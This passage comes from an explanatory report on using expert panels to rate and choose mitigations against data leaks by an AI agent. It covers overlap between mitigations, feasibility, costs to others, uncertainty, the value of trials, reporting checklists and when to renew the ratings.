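If A and B work independently, A leaves 60% of the expected loss and B leaves 75% of that, which is 45% of the original loss. Together they remove 55%, worth $550,000, and cost $350,000, so the net benefit is $200,000. But if B catches only problems that A would have stopped, the pair removes 40% and the net benefit falls to $50,000, which is $100,000 less than the firm would gain from either one alone.

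The panel's separate ratings of A and B are the same in both cases, so the firm can't use them to decide whether to buy both. The organisers have to ask another question, such as "If approval is already in place, what share of the remaining risk would the outside test remove?"

The Antarctic study shows how large the overlap can be. Its experts rated nine regional strategies separately and then as a package. Under severe warming, the nine separate benefit scores added up to 683, but the package scored only 277. Part of the gap arises because the researchers didn't count any improvement beyond a species group's current condition. The package also cost 9% less than the nine strategies added together, possibly because some of them share work such as wildlife surveys.

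A panel can't rate every combination of mitigations, since just ten allow more than a thousand. It makes sense to ask only about the few packages the firm might buy, especially those whose mitigations act on the same step towards a leak.

Uuk and colleagues asked experts to rate mitigations one by one and also to choose the ten they thought would reduce systemic risk most in combination. Some mitigations ranked higher in these choices than in the individual ratings, though the researchers say this may only reflect inconsistent answers. They reported how often experts picked each mitigation, which doesn't show which ones work well together or how much risk a set of ten would remove.

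### Allowing for ease of implementation

So far the calculation assumes that the firm gets each mitigation working. Suppose the chance of this is 60% for A, 80% for B and 95% for C. The expected benefits fall to $240,000, $200,000 and $95,000. If the firm pays the full cost whether or not the mitigation works, then on average A loses $10,000, B gains $100,000 and C gains $75,000. If the firm would notice early that A was failing and could abandon it after spending $50,000, A's expected cost would fall to $170,000 and its expected net benefit would be $70,000.

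Multiplying in this way is right only if the experts estimated the effect of a mitigation that works. Lee and colleagues met this condition by asking experts to estimate benefits on the assumption that a strategy would succeed. The experts separately estimated the chance that policymakers would adopt the strategy and the chance that it would then meet its aims. If the panel's item instead described ordinary practice, the firm should multiply only by the chance that it introduces approval at all, to avoid counting poor performance twice.

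A cheap mitigation can be worth choosing even if its chance of success is low. Reducing the impact of human activity had the lowest feasibility of the regional strategies, at 31%, but was the most cost-effective.

A ranking that leaves out feasibility and cost can be almost useless for spending decisions. *Risk Management Assessment Improves the Cost-Effectiveness of Invasive Species Prioritisation* examined 26 high-risk species that Great Britain might try to eradicate. Ranking them by risk alone was no more cost-effective than a random order, while including the feasibility of management improved cost-effectiveness nearly a hundredfold. Some of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers used the same management assessments to rank the species and to judge cost-effectiveness. The species were also all high-risk, so there was less difference in risk to rank them by. Still, a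 firm that funds mitigations for its biggest risks without considering feasibility and cost could make the same mistake.

### Costs and harms that fall on other people

The firm's $5 million covers only what a leak would cost the firm. Suppose customers would lose another $3 million through fraud and wasted time. The expected loss to everyone is then $1.6 million a year, and the net benefit is $390,000 for A and $300,000 for B, so A is clearly better. But approval also delays customers, and if those delays cost them $100,000 a year, A's net benefit drops to $290,000 and B is slightly ahead again. Counting only the customers' losses or only their delays would have been misleading.

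Sometimes nobody can estimate the costs to other people well enough to include them. Influencing climate policy, one of the Antarctic strategies, would cost the Antarctic community about $14 million, but that figure leaves out what the rest of the world would pay to cut emissions. Lee and colleagues therefore left the strategy out of their cost-effectiveness ranking, where it would have looked extremely cost-effective. An AI company should take the same care when it recommends a mitigation for its customers to carry out, because it may not be able to estimate their costs.

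### Harms too large or uncertain for an average

A 20% chance of losing $5 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 million. A large company can reasonably treat the two as equivalent, but a firm with only $3 million in reserve would go bankrupt after one leak. Even with the effects halved, approval would lower the firm's yearly chance of bankruptcy from 20% to 16%. The owners might sensibly pay a net $50,000 a year for that, just as people buy insurance that costs more on average than it pays out.

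The expected loss from a very rare disaster depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in ten million. The expected loss then ranges from $1 million down to $1,000 a year, and a mitigation that halves the risk for $50,000 is worth anywhere from ten times its price to one-hundredth of it.

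An organisation in this position can set a limit on the risk it will accept and look for the cheapest package that probably meets it. The limit is a value judgment, and it can change which package is chosen. Lee and colleagues looked for the strategies that would keep the most Antarctic species groups near their current condition on a budget of $250 million. Under severe warming, managing and protecting individual species was best if "near" meant 80% of the current condition. If it meant 90%, combining protected areas with better management of new infrastructure was best.

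### Choices that hold up under disagreement

The firm can choose without settling every disagreement by comparing the possible purchases under several assumptions and looking for one that does reasonably well under all of them. The next table shows net benefits in thousands of dollars a year. "Overlap" means that the weaker mitigations stop only leaks that the strongest one in the package would stop anyway.

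| Purchase | Panel's estimates, independent | Panel's estimates, overlap | Half the effects, independent | Half the effects, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 150 | −50 | −50 |
| B | 150 | 150 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| A and B | 200 | 50 | −50 | −150 |
| A and C | 190 | 130 | −30 | −70 |
| B and C | 205 | 130 | 49 | 5 |
| All three | 225 | 30 | −35 | −170 |

Buying all three is best if the panel is right and the effects are independent, but it could lose $170,000. B and C together never lose money and are never more than $25,000 short of the best choice, so they are the safest purchase here, even though C ranked last on net benefit in the first calculation.

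The result depends on which cases the firm includes. If the effects were independent and 1.5 times as large as the panel estimates, buying only B and C would leave the firm $69,000 worse off than buying all three. The organisers should therefore include cases in which the panel underestimates the effects as well as cases in which it overestimates them.

Kutej and Rass mention two more formal approaches to severe uncertainty. Robust Decision Making compares options across many possible futures, much as the table does with four. Info-Gap theory measures how wrong the estimates could be before an option stops being good enough. If "good enough" means not losing money, the effect could be 38% smaller than estimated for A, 60% for B and 80% for C.

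### When a trial is worth more than another round

More evidence is worth paying for only if it could change the choice. Suppose half the panel expects reviewers to stay alert, so that approval prevents 70% of leaks, and half expects them to tire, so that it prevents 10%. The firm considers both equally likely. It would gain $450,000 from approval in the first case and lose $150,000 in the second, for an average gain of $150,000. If the firm could find out which half was right before deciding, it would adopt approval only if reviewers would stay alert, and its average gain would rise to $225,000. Finding out is therefore worth up to $75,000 in the first year.

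Real trials can give the wrong answer. A trial that is wrong one time in five is worth only $15,000, because the firm would sometimes reject a good approval step and sometimes buy a poor one. A trial costing less than that could still be worth running, but one costing $30,000 would not be unless the firm expected to use the result for several years.

In *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues (2019) made this calculation from expert estimates for 20 threats to Australian wildlife. They scored each species' persistence from 0% to 100%. Managing the threats with current knowledge would raise the average score by 3.3 points, while managing them after removing all uncertainty would raise it by 12.6. The second figure is an upper limit, since no study removes all uncertainty.

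They suggest acting where the ranges of likely outcomes with and without management barely overlap, and doing research where they overlap widely. Learning exactly how well the actions reduced a threat had almost no value in their model, because any reduction was better than none and they assumed that managers could afford to act. A firm has to consider cost, so it should also check whether the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. If experts disagree about whether training prevents 5% or 15% of leaks, but it would pay for itself at either figure, the firm doesn't need a trial to settle the disagreement.

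Another survey round makes sense if the written reasons show that someone misread the item or has evidence the others haven't seen. If everyone understands the question and the panel is still divided over how quickly reviewers tire, the firm will learn more by sending reviewers fake requests for a month.

Waiting is also risky. In their OECD article, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe a dilemma between acting on limited information and waiting for data that may come too late to prevent harm. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that postponing a decision means choosing business as usual. The firm can avoid most of this problem by buying B and C now while it tests A.

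### What the report should disclose

Outsiders can check or reuse a panel's ratings only if the organisers publish enough detail. Two groups have used Delphi panels to draw up reporting checklists. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 items for health research. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 in a checklist called DELPHISTAR. Neither group designed its checklist for AI, but most of the items apply to any panel.

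| What readers need | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of the items | How organisers presented each question, with the questionnaire attached if possible | A description of the questionnaire |
| Panel | Selection criteria, recruitment and numbers at each step | Selection criteria, recruitment and numbers in each round |
| Interests | Conflicts of interest and how organisers managed them | Funding; an item that mentioned conflicts of interest narrowly failed, with 73% support |
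| Full distributions | Summary figures such as medians or ranges are enough | Results for each round; sharing the dataset got only 61% support |
| Dissent | No separate item | How organisers handled it |
| Changes between rounds | Which items changed, when and why | Results for each round |
| Date | Start date and length of each step | Failed, with 67% support |

DELPHISTAR's threshold was 75%. A panel on AI mitigations should disclose all seven, including the ones that failed. An undated rating is of little use, because the firm may have replaced its agent since. Medians aren't enough, because readers with different costs need to see how many experts put the effect above their break-even point. The organisers should publish each expert's estimate and interval anonymously, leaving out job titles that would identify people on a small panel. They should also give the estimates before and after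 any correction.

Changes between rounds can hide disagreement that matters to the decision. In the earlier example, two of the seven experts first thought approval would prevent less than 25% of leaks, too little to cover its cost. By the second round, no expert's estimate was below 25%. A reader who saw only the final answers would think no expert had doubted that approval was worth the money.

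Organisers should also report what they changed after the last round. ACCORD's own panel rejected an item on the role of patients and the public because it had 76% support in the final round, below the required 80%. The steering committee then voted unanimously to put it back on the checklist. That may well have been a good decision, and readers can judge it because Gattrell and colleagues published the votes and their reasons.

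### When to renew the ratings

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, mitigations work better in some deployments than in others, and sophisticated attackers can get around them. A rating can therefore go out of date even if the mitigation stays the same. The firm should ask the panel to rate the approval step again if the agent gains new powers or access to new data, if attackers find a way around it, or if another mitigation changes which risks are left for the approval step to stop.

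Break-even points are useful for deciding when to reconsider a mitigation. Approval covers its cost only if it prevents at least 25% of leaks. In the earlier risk model, reviewers see two-thirds of dangerous exports, so they have to refuse at least 38% of those they see. The firm should reconsider approval, without waiting for a new panel, if reviewers refuse less than 38% of the fake requests or if the yearly cost rises above $400,000.

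Even without such a trigger, it seems sensible to let the ratings expire after the twelve months the item covered. The organisers can then ask again only about the steps that have changed. They can also repeat a few old items word for word with some of the same experts, to tell a change of opinion from a change of panel. Under ACCORD, anyone updating an earlier exercise should cite the original and explain why it needed an update.
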